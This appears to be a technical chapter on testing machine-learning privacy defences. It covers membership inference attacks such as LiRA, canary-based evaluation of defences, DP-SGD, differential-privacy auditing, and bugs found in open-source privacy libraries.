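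In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) tested a loss-based attack on a classifier trained on half of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training photographs. The attack correctly guessed whether a photograph had been used in training 60% of the time. Among the 1% of photographs with the lowest loss, where the attack was most confident of membership, it was right only 48% of the time. All of the 1% with the highest loss were non-members, so the attack could reliably identify some photographs that the classifier had not trained on, but none that it had.

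Carlini and colleagues compare two imaginary attacks that both have an average accuracy of 50.05%. The first identifies a known 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses at random about everyone else, while the second has the same 50.05% chance of being right about each person. The first exposes one person in a thousand, but the second is useless. Two rates distinguish these attacks. The *true positive rate* is the share of members that an attack correctly flags, and the *false positive rate* is the share of non-members that it wrongly flags.

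They therefore recommend reporting the true positive rate at a very low false positive rate, such as 0.1%. At that level, the loss attack found no members.

### The likelihood-ratio attack

A single threshold works badly because some records are easier to classify than others. A classifier will probably label a clear photograph of a dog correctly whether or not it trained on that photograph, so a low loss is weak evidence that it did. A low loss on a strange photograph is much better evidence. The likelihood-ratio attack (LiRA), which Carlini and colleagues introduced in the same paper, accounts for this by comparing the target model with other models on the same record.

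The attacker first trains many *shadow models*, which imitate the target, on random samples of similar data. Each record goes into the training data of half of them. The attacker then notes the probability $p$ that each shadow model gives to the record's correct label, and converts it to a score

$$\phi(p)=\log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

Probabilities bunch up near 0 and 1, but these scores roughly follow a bell curve. The attacker fits one bell curve (a Gaussian, described by a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$) to the scores from models that trained on the record, and another to the scores from models that did not. The last step is to compute the target model's score $\phi_{\text{obs}}$ and ask which curve explains it better:

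$$\Lambda=\frac{\mathcal{N}(\phi_{\text{obs}}\mid\mu_{\text{in}},\sigma_{\text{in}}^2)}{\mathcal{N}(\phi_{\text{obs}}\mid\mu_{\text{out}},\sigma_{\text{out}}^2)}.$$

If $\Lambda$ exceeds a threshold, the attacker guesses "member". In the invented example below, the target model gives the correct label a probability of 98% on two records, so both have a score of $\log(0.98/0.02)\approx 3.89$.

| | Unusual record | Ordinary record |
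|---|---|---|
| Mean score of models that trained on it | 4.0 | 4.2 |
| Mean score of models that did not | 1.0 | 3.8 |
| Standard deviation of both groups | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Target model's score | 3.89 | 3.89 |
| Ratio $\Lambda$ | 65 | 0.84 |

For the unusual record, the ratio is $\exp\big(\tfrac12[(3.89-1)^2-(3.89-4)^2]\big)\approx 65$, so the target's score is about 65 times as likely if the model trained on the record. For the ordinary record, the score is slightly more likely if the model did not train on it. The loss attack can't tell these records apart because their losses are identical.

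This *online* version requires new shadow models for each new record the attacker wants to test. An *offline* version needs less computation. It uses only models that did not train on the record, and calculates how often such a model would score at least as high as the target. For the unusual record, this would happen about 0.2% of the time, so the offline attack would flag it at a false positive rate of 1% but not at 0.1%.

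The bell curves also let the attacker estimate rare events from few models. Suppose the attacker wants the score that only one in a thousand models not trained on a record would exceed. Finding it by counting would require at least a thousand such models. Carlini and colleagues trained 256 models, half of them on any given record, and used the same models for every record in the dataset. Each took six minutes to train, for a total of about 26 hours of computing.

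On CIFAR-10, at a false positive rate of 0.1%, LiRA found 8.4% of members, an older attack that concentrates on unusual records found 2.2%, and the loss attack found none. LiRA's average accuracy was 64%, only slightly above the loss attack's 59%, while the older attack's was only 53.5%. LiRA is still the main benchmark for new methods, according to *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* (2026).

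### Three faults in the usual test

Privacy researchers had already made some of the same mistakes as the designers of image defences. Song and Mittal (2020), in *Systematic Evaluation of Privacy Risks of Machine Learning Models*, re-tested two defences whose designers had reported that attacks did little better than random guessing. One, MemGuard, adds noise to a model's outputs, chosen to confuse a neural network that guesses membership. Song and Mittal replaced the network with simple thresholds, set separately for each class. On a dataset of hospital patients, the attack's accuracy rose from 50.3% to 74.2%. The other defence, which trains the model against a membership-guessing network, protected members no better than stopping the training early.

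In *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) found that weak attacks were still common four years later, and that designers compared their defences with poorly tuned versions of differential privacy. Their most original criticism was that even the true positive rate at a low false positive rate averages over everyone in the data.

A deliberately absurd defence called "name and shame" illustrates this. It ignores the training data except to announce whether one particular person's record is in it. If the data contain 25,000 people, a perfect attack finds only that one, a true positive rate of 0.004%. By the usual test, this is nearly perfect privacy, even though that person has none. Adding more people to the data would improve the result further.

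Ordinary models have a milder form of the same problem. Aerni and colleagues used 20,000 undefended CIFAR-10 classifiers, each trained on a random half of the photographs. Across the whole dataset, LiRA found about 4% of members at a false positive rate of 0.1%. They also calculated both rates separately for each photograph, using the models that had trained on it and those that had not. For the most exposed photograph, the attack detected membership 99.9% of the time at the same false positive rate.

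The most exposed photographs included wrongly labelled ones, such as people labelled "truck", and odd ones, such as a boat on land. The equivalent in a medical dataset might be a patient with a rare combination of illnesses, who may also be among those harmed most by exposure.

### 500 canaries and 64 models

Training 20,000 models to test every defence is impractical. Aerni and colleagues get a similar answer from 64 models by using *canaries*, which are records that a tester deliberately inserts into the training data to measure how much the model reveals about them. They choose 500 canaries that resemble the most exposed records and put each one into the training data of a random half of the models. The other 49,500 records go into every model's training data. Each model is the target once, with the other 63 as its shadow models.

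This gives $64\times500=32{,}000$ guesses, about 16,000 of them on canaries that the target had not trained on. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, about 16 of those guesses would be false alarms, which is enough to estimate the rate reasonably well. With one model and 500 canaries, a single false alarm would exceed that rate.

The result depends heavily on the choice of canaries. The attack would find about 4% of 500 photographs picked at random, as in the full dataset. It finds the single most exposed photograph 99.9% of the time, but the rate for the 500 most exposed is 63%, because exposure falls quickly after the first few. Photographs with random wrong labels came close to 99.9%, because a model will call a dog labelled "ship" a dog unless it has memorised the wrong label in training.

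Learning one canary must also not help the model learn the others. If a tester inserted 500 pictures of boats on land, the model would learn that boats can be on land, and none of the pictures would be unusual any more. Random wrong labels avoid this problem because they contain no pattern to learn.

### Adapting the attack to five defences

Aerni and colleagues applied this test to five defences without formal guarantees. Four come from published work on privacy. The fifth, self-supervised learning, is a training method that people sometimes assume is private.

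- *HAMP* trains the model to be less confident. When someone queries the model, it also replaces the confidence scores with random ones, keeping only the order of the classes.
- *RelaxLoss* stops the loss on the training data from falling below a set level, partly reversing the training when it does.
- *SELENA* trains 25 models on overlapping parts of the data, then trains a final model on their answers. For each record, only models that did not train on it may answer.
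- *Data-free distillation* trains the final model on synthetic images, which a model with access to the private data has labelled.
- *Self-supervised learning* first learns to describe images without using their labels, then fits a simple classifier to those descriptions.

HAMP disables LiRA by randomising the confidence scores it uses, much as rounding an image's colours disables a gradient attack. LiRA therefore found only 2.1% of members across the dataset. But HAMP still has to give the right label, and Aerni and colleagues built an attack that uses only that label. It gives the model 18 slightly shifted or mirrored copies of a photograph and records which ones are labelled correctly. A model tends to get more copies right if it trained on the original. The attacker uses shadow models to learn which patterns of right and wrong answers indicate membership. This attack found almost three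 times as many members as LiRA, and it found 28.5% when tested with wrongly labelled canaries.

Self-supervised learning required a different change because most of the training ignores labels, so the loss on a label is weak evidence of membership. The training instead teaches the model to produce similar descriptions of two altered copies of the same image, and these descriptions are usually more similar for images in the training data. For a version called MoCo, LiRA found 2.0% of members. Measuring similarity through the classifier's outputs raised this to 3.6%, and measuring it directly on the descriptions raised it to 23.6%. Mislabelled images make poor canaries here, so the researchers inserted photographs from ImageNet, which look unlike the rest of the data. The attack found 65.0% of those. Some of this increase comes from greater access to the model rather than a better attack, because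 the strongest version needs the part that produces the descriptions.

SELENA's designers had proved that its first stage reveals nothing about a record when someone queries that record alone, but the proof does not cover queries on similar records. Suppose the data contain a wrongly labelled image of a cat and a near-copy with the right label. When SELENA queries its models on the near-copy, some of the models it uses were trained on the wrongly labelled image and output its wrong label. Using canaries with such near-copies raised the detection rate from 13.8% to 52.7%.

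The table shows true positive rates at a false positive rate of 0.1%. The last column gives the classifier's ordinary accuracy with the canaries in its training data.

| Defence | LiRA, whole dataset | Fitted test, canaries | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.4% | 100.0% | 94.1% |
| HAMP | 2.1% | 28.5% | 88.0% |
| RelaxLoss | 2.2% | 74.1% | 88.6% |
| SELENA | 6.8% | 52.7% | 92.9% |
| Data-free distillation | 1.3% | 72.2% | 91.8% |
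| Self-supervised (MoCo) | 2.0% | 65.0% | 88.4% |
| DP-SGD, tuned for 88% accuracy | 0.7% | 2.7% | 88.3% |
| DP-SGD, tuned for 91% accuracy | 2.2% | 9.5% | 91.1% |

Data-free distillation ranks best of the five defences in the first column and second worst in the next. Earlier papers had argued that it was private because the synthetic images did not look like the originals. The attack on both this defence and RelaxLoss was still plain LiRA, so their whole increase between the two columns comes from testing the records most at risk.

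### Clipped and noised gradients

The last two rows show DP-SGD, the usual way to train a neural network with differential privacy. Ordinary training repeatedly takes a small batch of records, works out for each one how the weights should change to reduce its loss, and applies the average change. DP-SGD modifies this in two ways. It shrinks any record's proposed change that is larger than a limit $C$, and it adds random noise to the total. With $g_i$ for the gradient of record $i$, $B$ for the batch size and $\eta$ for the step size, the weights $\theta$ change by

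$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\frac{\eta}{B}\Big[\sum_{i=1}^{B} g_i\cdot\min\Big(1,\frac{C}{\lVert g_i\rVert}\Big)+\text{noise}\Big],$$

where the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma C$. Clipping limits how far one record can pull the model, and the noise hides some of what remains.

With enough noise, DP-SGD gives a formal privacy guarantee, and a number $\varepsilon$ describes its strength (smaller is stronger). A strong guarantee has $\varepsilon$ around 1, and designers often compare their own defences with DP-SGD at values up to 8. On CIFAR-10, the noise needed to reach these values makes the classifier inaccurate. None of the papers that proposed the five defences had compared its method with a DP-SGD classifier above 80% accuracy, so DP-SGD always seemed to reduce accuracy too much.

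Aerni and colleagues reasoned that if the other defences need no guarantee, DP-SGD shouldn't need one either. They used recent improvements to the method and reduced the noise until accuracy reached 88% in one version and 91% in the other, which raised $\varepsilon$ to about 3,600 and 180 million. Even the smaller value allows a single record to change the probability of an outcome by a factor with more than 1,500 digits, so the guarantee was meaningless. Yet the attack found only 2.7% and 9.5% of the canaries. HAMP, the best of the five other defences, exposed ten times as many canaries as the 88% version and was slightly less accurate.

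Nobody has fully explained why DP-SGD protects so well with so little noise. The formal analysis assumes the worst possible data and an attacker who sees every training step, and real cases are less extreme. Clipping probably provides much of the protection. Mislabelled or unusual records are most at risk and tend to produce large gradients, which clipping limits.

DP-SGD loses this advantage at higher accuracy. When Aerni and colleagues raised its accuracy to 91.8%, the attack found 63.2% of canaries, a larger share than for SELENA, which was also more accurate. This may be unavoidable, because a model may have to memorise some rare examples to classify similar ones correctly. The DP-SGD results also come from one dataset and, like all results from attacks, are lower bounds on leakage. The researchers tried three kinds of canary but knew of no attack fitted to DP-SGD that beats LiRA when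 the attacker sees only the finished model. Well-tuned DP-SGD is still the baseline for judging a new defence.

### Defences that hide one trace and leave another

*Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales* (2026), cited earlier as an example of a defence-adaptive attack, found the same problem in tokenizers. A tokenizer's vocabulary consists of strings that occur often in its training text. Common strings get in regardless of who supplies the text, but a rare string may get in only because one website used it repeatedly. An attacker can therefore train shadow tokenizers, identify which tokens are rare, and check how much of a website's text consists of rare tokens in the target's vocabulary.

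One defence deletes the tokens most distinctive of the websites in the training data. It lowered the AUC of an unchanged attack from 0.822 to 0.548, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. Changing the attack to give more weight to moderately rare tokens raised the AUC to 0.653. Another attack reached 0.694 by exploiting the deletion. When a token is deleted, the tokenizer splits text from a website that relied on it into more, smaller pieces, and the attacker can measure this. An attacker who knew about the defence could therefore recover about half of the lost AUC.

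A defence that limits each website's influence on the vocabulary held the attack's AUC to 0.523 for a vocabulary of 12,000 tokens. The AUC was 0.725 at 200,000 tokens, a realistic size for a large language model, so a defence that fails in use would have passed a small-scale test.

AUC averages an attack's performance over all false positive rates, so it can hide poor performance at low ones, as Carlini and colleagues point out. Against a defence that prunes rare tokens, the new attack had a higher AUC than an older one but found only about 13% to 16% of members at a false positive rate of 1%, compared with 22% to 31% for the older attack. A tester should run both attacks and report the better result at each false positive rate.

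### Trying to recover what a model has unlearned

*Machine unlearning* tries to remove the influence of particular records from a model already trained on them, for example when someone asks a company to delete their data. Researchers divide the training data into a *forget set*, which the model should lose, and a *retain set*, which it should keep. Ideally, the resulting model behaves like one trained from scratch on the retain set alone. According to *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning* (2026), there is little agreement on how to measure success.

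Most tests of unlearned language models use direct questions about the forgotten material. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026) takes methods that do well on such tests and subjects them to eight families of attack, which use prompts designed to extract the material. Several methods that retrain a small Llama model had mostly taught it not to answer direct questions. They scored above 0.91 on forget quality, a standard measure with a maximum of 1, but between 72.8% and 84.3% of responses to the attacks still leaked the information, compared with 87.5% before unlearning.

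A language model scored these responses, and any score above 0.2 counted as a leak. That threshold is low, so some lucky guesses may have been included. The best control is to run the same attacks on a model that never saw the data. If they appear to recover something from that model too, the tester should not attribute that result to the unlearning method.

*Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) starts from the principle that no method should be able to recover what a model has truly unlearned. Its tests add related passages or questions to the prompt that get gradually closer to the forgotten material. Taken literally, the principle is too strict, because anyone can teach a model a fact again. It is more useful to test whether the unlearned model recovers the material faster, or from weaker hints, than a model that was never trained on it.

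Some unlearning methods survive their designers' adaptive attacks. *Mitigating Private Data Leakage in LLMs with Whiteout* (2026) overwrites private information with false "camouflage" data. In one test, an attacker retrains the model on four pieces of removed information to see whether a fifth comes back. In another, the attacker knows the exact camouflage data and training settings and tries to undo the overwriting. Both attacks had a 0% success rate. But after the second, the model answered the private question with gibberish, so the attack may have damaged the model too much to show whether the information was still there. A gentler attack, stopped at several points, would test this better.

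### How serious a threat is membership inference?

In *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference Attacks*, Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026) argue that membership inference is a weak threat under realistic conditions, and that developers who use it to measure privacy adopt excessive defences. They point out that in medicine even a 1% loss of performance can do harm, especially in diagnosing rare diseases.

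One review covered 13 well-known attacks in 61 combinations of attack and dataset. To count as a threat, an attack had to work on a competitive model that does not overfit, meaning it does nearly as well on new data as on its training data. The attack also had to be practical to run, and at least 95% of the people it flagged had to be in the training data. No attack met all these conditions. Many studies had used models that nobody would deploy.

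The 95% condition depends on how many of the people an attacker checks are members. If $\pi$ is that share, then the *precision*, the share of flagged people who really are members, is

$$\text{precision}=\frac{\pi\cdot\text{TPR}}{\pi\cdot\text{TPR}+(1-\pi)\cdot\text{FPR}},$$

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. Most studies assume that half the candidates are members. Jebreel and colleagues use 10%, and in practice the share may be lower still. Putting the CIFAR-10 results at a false positive rate of 0.1% into their formula gives the following.

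| | True positive rate | Precision if 10% are members | Precision if 1% are members |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiRA, whole dataset | 8.4% | 90% | 46% |
| Most exposed photograph | 99.9% | 99% | 91% |

The first row supports the objection. If 1% of candidates are members, more than half of the candidates LiRA flags are not members, so anyone it flags can plausibly deny having been in the data. The second row supports Aerni and colleagues, because the most exposed record passes the 95% test at the share of members that Jebreel and colleagues chose. At a 1% share, the attacker would still be right about nine times in ten.

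An outside attacker might not do this well. In *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues, 2026), the attacker must set the threshold using only shadow models, and the classifier's training includes standard measures against overfitting. On CIFAR-10, these measures lowered LiRA's true positive rate from 10.3% to 2.7%. Starting from a model already trained on other images lowered it to 0.5%. The classifier's accuracy also rose from 93.6% to 97.0%. The attacker's thresholds worked poorly on the target, and repeated runs flagged different records, although the ranking of records by risk was more stable.

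A developer should take these measures first, since they improve both privacy and accuracy. But the results are averages over the whole dataset, which are a poor measure of the risk to the most exposed person. RelaxLoss, which also works by limiting overfitting, brought the average down to 2.2%, yet the attack still found 74.1% of the canaries. Only a test with canaries would show whether combining these measures with an already trained model does better.

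In their critical review, Jebreel and colleagues also describe a "membership paradox". Unless the training data cover a whole population, an attacker who finds a match can't be sure that it belongs to the right person, since someone else may share the same known details. If the data cover everyone, the attacker already knows that the person is included. This is a good argument about attackers who want to learn an unknown detail, such as a salary, from a partial record. It is weaker when membership itself is the secret, as with the patients of an HIV clinic, and the record is as distinctive as a brain scan. The attacker would still need to have the scan without knowing the diagnosis, which rules out most strangers but perhaps not an insurer or a former employer.

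The condition on computation is the least convincing. It classes any attack that trains two or more extra models as demanding, even if each takes only six minutes to train. A developer testing a defence already has the data and training code, so can run the attack with fewer resources than an outsider.

Jebreel and colleagues advise developers to avoid protections that reduce accuracy unless the data meet their conditions. That is reasonable for a model trained on grocery purchases. A clinic has more reason to test how well its model protects the patient most at risk, and to consider DP-SGD if the attack still finds the canaries after the clinic has tried measures that don't reduce accuracy. DP-SGD lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by three to six points, and the clinic would have to consider the harm from wrong diagnoses if its model lost that much accuracy.

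## Testing defences that come with a mathematical guarantee

Attack tests give only a lower bound on a defence's risk. A proof can give an upper bound, because it covers every attack within its assumptions, including attacks nobody has thought of. Some privacy methods, some image classifiers and a few designs for language-model agents come with such a proof.

Defences with a mathematical guarantee are still worth attacking. The program may differ from the algorithm in the proof, in which case the theorem doesn't apply to it. The proof's assumptions may not hold where people use the defence. The proven bound may also be far above the real risk, so that the designer is adding more noise and losing more accuracy than necessary.

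### What differential privacy promises

Let $M$ be a randomised algorithm, such as a training program that adds noise, and let $M(D)$ be its output on a dataset $D$. Two datasets are *neighbours* if one contains exactly one record that the other lacks. The algorithm satisfies $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differential privacy if, for every pair of neighbours $D$ and $D'$ and every set $A$ of possible outputs,

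$$\Pr[M(D)\in A]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in A]+\delta.$$

Under differential privacy, adding or removing one record can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most $e^{\varepsilon}$, apart from a small allowance $\delta$, often 0.00001.

The limit on membership inference follows in one step. Suppose $D$ contains a certain patient's record and $D'$ does not. Whatever method an attacker uses, it leads to the guess "member" for some outputs and "non-member" for the rest. Let $A$ be the set of outputs that lead to "member". Then $\Pr[M(D)\in A]$ is the true positive rate, $\Pr[M(D')\in A]$ is the false positive rate, and the definition becomes

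$$\text{TPR}\le e^{\varepsilon}\cdot\text{FPR}+\delta.$$

This limit holds regardless of the attacker's computing power or knowledge, even if the attacker already knows every other record in the data. Swapping $D$ and $D'$ gives a matching limit on how reliably an attacker can identify non-members. The table shows what the two limits allow when $\delta$ is zero. Its last column applies when a coin toss decides whether the record is in the data.

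| $\varepsilon$ | Highest true positive rate at a false positive rate of 0.1% | Highest accuracy on a coin toss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11% | 52.5% |
| 1 | 0.27% | 73.1% |
| 3 | 2.0% | 95.3% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 99.97% |

At $\varepsilon=8$, the proof alone would allow an attack that finds nearly every member.

The definition protects one record at a time. If a patient has ten records in the data, applying the inequality ten times gives a factor of $e^{10\varepsilon}$, so an $\varepsilon$ of 1 per record becomes 10 for the patient. Differential privacy also does not hide facts about populations. A study showing that smoking causes cancer reveals something about every smoker, including those who never took part.

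### Turning the limit into an audit

An attack that exceeds the limit refutes the claimed $\varepsilon$. To find out how large $\varepsilon$ must be, an auditor solves the inequality for it and puts in the cautious end of each estimate:

$$\varepsilon\ge\log\frac{\text{TPR}_L-\delta}{\text{FPR}_U}.$$

Here $\text{TPR}_L$ is a lower confidence limit on the true positive rate and $\text{FPR}_U$ is an upper confidence limit on the false positive rate. In *Canaries in the Bank*, Aketi, Ullah and Gade (2026) use this formula and its counterpart for non-members, and report the higher bound.

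In an invented example, an auditor trains 370 models on data that include a canary and 370 on the same data without it. The attack flags the canary in 130 of the first group and none of the second. With 95% confidence, the true positive rate is at least 0.30 and the false positive rate is at most 0.01. If $\delta$ is negligible, $\varepsilon$ is at least $\log(0.30/0.01)=\log 30\approx 3.4$.

This result refutes a claim of $\varepsilon=1$, under which an attack with a false positive rate of 1% could find at most 2.7% of members. It neither refutes nor proves a claim of $\varepsilon=8$. The true value could be 3.4, 8, or even 20 if the attack was too weak to show it.

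An audit of this size could not have refuted the claim of 8 anyway. If an attack raises no false alarms in $n$ models, the upper limit on its false positive rate is about $3.7/n$, so even a perfect attack establishes a lower bound of only about $\log(n/3.7)$. To exceed 8, the auditor would need about 11,000 models with the canary and as many without. Many auditors therefore fit bell curves to the attack's scores, as LiRA does, which lets a few hundred models support a much higher bound. Modi, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD*, use such shortcuts but warn that they can inflate the result and are not always formally valid.

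### Bugs in open-source privacy libraries

An audit based on a program's final output can show that something is wrong but not where. *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (Cebere, Erb and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that examines the program's internals instead.

The tool checks the *sensitivity*, the most that one record can change the result of a calculation. A count of patients has a sensitivity of 1. A standard method, the Laplace mechanism, adds random noise whose scale is the sensitivity divided by $\varepsilon$. If a programmer underestimates the sensitivity, the noise is too small and the guarantee fails.

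The method, which Cebere and colleagues call record-and-replay, has three steps:

1. The program runs on a small made-up dataset. The tool records every call to a noise-adding function, including its input, settings and output, and the state of the random-number generator.
2. The program runs again on a neighbouring dataset. This time, each noise-adding function returns the output recorded in the first run.
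3. The tool compares the two runs.

Private data should affect the rest of the program only through the noisy outputs, which are now the same in both runs. The program should therefore make the same calls in the same order, and any value that a developer has marked as independent of the data should stay the same. If the calls or marked values differ, private information has reached the rest of the program without passing through the noise. The inputs to the noise-adding functions may differ, but by no more than the declared sensitivity.

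Cebere and colleagues demonstrate this with a program that counts records, doubles the count and adds noise suited to a sensitivity of 1. The test needs no attack and only two runs, one on a dataset of three records and one on a dataset of four. The doubled counts, 6 and 8, differ by 2, so the tool reports an error at the call that adds the noise. The real $\varepsilon$ is twice the claimed one.

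If developers don't trust the noise-adding function either, a second version of the tool runs that function many times on the two recorded inputs. It estimates how easily someone could tell the two sets of outputs apart, then combines the estimates for all such functions into an $\varepsilon$ for the whole program. This takes much less computation than running the whole program thousands of times.

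Cebere and colleagues applied the tool to 12 open-source libraries and reported 13 privacy violations. Their summary table marks only 12 faults, in eight of the libraries. One of these, in SmartNoise SQL, makes the software overstate the privacy loss, which reduces accuracy unnecessarily but exposes nobody's data. The table below gives some of the more serious faults.

| Library | Fault | Consequence |
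|---|---|---|
| SmartNoise SDK | Limits extreme values, then calculates from the original data | One extreme record can change the result by any amount |
| Diffprivlib, linear regression | Uses only the lower end of a variable's range to work out the sensitivity | If the range starts at 0, the program may add no noise |
| Diffprivlib, logistic regression | Takes the list of classes from the private data | One patient with a rare diagnosis adds a class to the model |
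| MOSTLY AI | Counts the privacy cost of only one of two noisy steps | The real $\varepsilon$ can be twice the reported one |

These programs relied on sound theorems but had mistakes in the ordinary code around them. In the Private-PGM library, one method sets its sensitivity too low. The original research code had the right value, and someone apparently introduced the error when moving the method into the library. Opacus, a widely used library for DP-SGD, bases a setting on the exact number of training records. The proof assumes neighbouring datasets that differ by one record, so that number is private too. The leak matters mainly for small datasets. A user had reported a similar problem more than two years earlier, and the developers had not fixed it.

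The true number of faults is probably higher, because Cebere and colleagues stopped examining each implementation once they found a fault in it. A clean result means only that the datasets they tried did not trigger a fault. The tool could miss a failure that occurs once in 10,000 runs, or one that only unusual data would trigger. It also requires control of the program's random numbers. The audit covered only Python programs running on a single machine.

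Even so, developers have little reason to skip a test that needs no more resources than an ordinary software test. Cebere and colleagues also recommend building on libraries such as OpenDP, which let programmers combine only components with known sensitivities. They found no faults in the two OpenDP methods they tested.

### Auditing with a single training run

Measuring the leakage of a large neural network directly would require training thousands of copies of it, which an auditor can't do. In 2023, Thomas Steinke and colleagues showed how to use one training run instead. The auditor prepares perhaps 1,000 canaries, tosses a coin for each, trains the model on the ones whose coin landed heads, and tries to work out every toss from the trained model.

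Xiang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Tight Privacy Audit in One Run*, treat this as guessing hidden bits. Suppose the auditor sees an output that is $e^{L}$ times as likely under one result of the coin toss as under the other. The best guess is then wrong with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{L}}.$$

If $\delta$ is zero, $L$ can never exceed $\varepsilon$, so the probability that a guess is right can't exceed $e^{\varepsilon}/(1+e^{\varepsilon})$. This formula produced the coin-toss column in the table of limits. Guesses about canaries in the same run may depend on one another, but Xiang and colleagues proved that this dependence can't push them past the limit. The auditor can therefore calculate how surprising a given number of correct guesses would be.

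One-run audits give lower bounds near zero when $\varepsilon$ is small. At $\varepsilon=0.1$, even the best possible attack gets only about 525 of 1,000 guesses right, and someone guessing at random gets at least 526 right about 5% of the time. The auditor can't distinguish the attack from random guessing, so the lower bound is zero even though the model leaks a little information. Real attacks do worse than the best possible one because most outputs reveal far less than the definition allows, so the same problem occurs at larger values of $\varepsilon$.

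The number of canaries also limits how large an $\varepsilon$ the audit can establish. Even if all 1,000 guesses are right, the auditor can be 95% confident only that each guess had at least a 99.7% chance of being right, which corresponds to an $\varepsilon$ of about 5.8. Adding canaries raises this limit slowly and can weaken the audit, because training on one canary can change the model's response to another. Dagréou, Dorseuil and colleagues (2026), in *Detectability without Interference*, therefore design canaries that strongly affect their own scores and barely affect one another's.

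The method of analysis also matters. The original bound contains a term that grows with the number of canaries times $\delta$. When Xiang and colleagues tested it on a simple noise mechanism with $\delta=0.01$, it gave no useful result with more than 100 canaries. Their own analysis avoids this term and gave bounds close to the true $\varepsilon$.

*Let's Ask Gauss* (Agrawal, Wei and colleagues, 2026) also improves on the original method. Earlier methods discard information by reducing each canary's score to a yes-or-no guess, but Agrawal and colleagues keep the scores. They add up how far each noisy training step moved in the canary's direction, then fit one bell curve to the totals for canaries in the training data and another to the totals for those left out. They calculate $\varepsilon$ from the two curves and, to be cautious, report the lowest value consistent with the data at 95% confidence.

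They compared their method with the 2023 method and a 2024 refinement by Saeed Mahloujifar and colleagues. They tested the methods on a correct version of DP-SGD and three versions in which they had planted bugs. The claimed $\varepsilon$ was 8 for every version, so an audit detects a bug if its lower bound on $\varepsilon$ exceeds 8.

| Version of DP-SGD | True $\varepsilon$ | 2023 method | 2024 method | 2026 method |
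|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 8.0 | 3.3 | 4.7 | 6.7 |
| Half the necessary noise | 22.0 | 5.5 | 9.4 | 15.8 |
| Twice as many training steps as planned | 12.1 | 4.3 | 6.7 | 9.8 |
| Each record used twice as often as planned | 18.9 | 5.5 | 9.4 | 16.2 |

The 2023 method missed all three bugs, the 2024 method caught two, and the new one caught all three. A developer using the 2023 method would have approved a program whose $\varepsilon$ was almost three times what it should have been.

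The new method assumes that the scores follow bell curves. They did in these tests, but a bug that changed the shape of the curves could make the bound wrong. The auditor must also see every noisy training step. A developer checking its own code can do this, but most outsiders see only the finished model.

### When the proof allows more than any attack achieves

A large gap between the proven $\varepsilon$ and the audited one may mean that the proof overestimates the privacy loss or that the attacks are too weak. The gap is extreme for the more private DP-SGD classifier that Aerni and colleagues tested, which has a proven $\varepsilon$ of about 3,600. Finding 2.7% of canaries at a false positive rate of 0.1% establishes an $\varepsilon$ of only $\log 27\approx 3.3$ by the audit formula, ignoring sampling error.

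The gap exists partly because the proof assumes the worst possible data. Aketi and colleagues measured this for Private Evolution, a method that uses private records to produce synthetic text. A server sends machine-written candidate texts to users' devices, each device votes for the candidates closest to its user's own texts, and the server sees only the total votes plus noise. The auditors replaced 64 of the 8,192 candidates with probes meant to attract the votes of one known user.

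The proven $\varepsilon$ was 1.695. The strongest attack established an $\varepsilon$ of 0.68 when the known user was a real person with ordinary reviews or tweets, and 1.11 when the user was invented and had random strings as records. Less information probably leaks about ordinary people because their votes resemble other people's. But the proof also has to cover unusual users, and the second result shows that its bound was not wildly pessimistic for them.

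In August 2026, Modi and colleagues proposed that designers try to lower the audited $\varepsilon$ as well as the proven one. They added a filter to DP-SGD. At regular intervals, the filter scores each training record by its effect on the model and permanently drops the highest-scoring ones, usually the top five in each class. It drops between 6.5% and 10% of the data over a training run.

Dropping records based on the data could easily break a privacy proof, so Modi and colleagues let the filter score each record using only that record and the current model, which is already private. If two datasets differ in one record and the filter removes the same number of top-scoring records from each, the remaining datasets differ in at most one record. The usual proof therefore still applies at every step, and the proven $\varepsilon$ does not change.

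The filter lowered the audited $\varepsilon$ a lot. With a proven $\varepsilon$ of 10, audits of ordinary DP-SGD gave lower bounds between 0.47 and 3.46 for three kinds of carefully built canary on two image datasets. With the filter, the same audits gave zero in four of the six cases and at most 0.69 in the other two. In a separate comparison across 25 settings, accuracy fell by about 1.5 percentage points or less in all but one, where it fell from 87.7% to 83.1%.

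Modi and colleagues acknowledge two explanations for a near-zero audit result. Either the filtered algorithm leaks much less than its proof allows, or current audits miss some of the leakage. Canaries are meant to be unusual, and the filter removes unusual records, so the result may mainly show that the filter removed the canaries.

They then tried to defeat their own filter. First they searched for a canary image that would stay in the training data, but the filter still removed every version long before training ended. They had more success with an attacker who controls the gradients that canaries produce. They made 500 canaries with gradients of size 1 in one direction and 600 with gradients of size 5/6 in the opposite direction. The two groups cancel out, because $500\times 1=600\times\tfrac{5}{6}$. The filter removed only the group with the larger gradients, which exposed the other.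 The audited $\varepsilon$ for the canaries as a group rose from 4.43 without the filter to 27.26 with it. (This doesn't contradict the proven 10, which applies to a single record.)

That attack requires knowledge of the filter's settings and direct control of gradients, and Modi and colleagues could not reproduce it with real inputs. But it shows that a filter can increase leakage in some cases, which the proof does not rule out. The filter probably protects the unusual people whose records it drops, but the model then learns less about people like them. A hospital should promise patients only the proven $\varepsilon$, since a better attack could raise the audited $\varepsilon$.

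### Certified robustness for image classifiers

Adversarial training makes an image classifier harder to attack but doesn't guarantee that it will resist attacks nobody has tried. *Randomized smoothing* does provide a guarantee, for changes up to a certain size. The system makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common label. In 2019, Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved how much the original image can be changed without changing this label.

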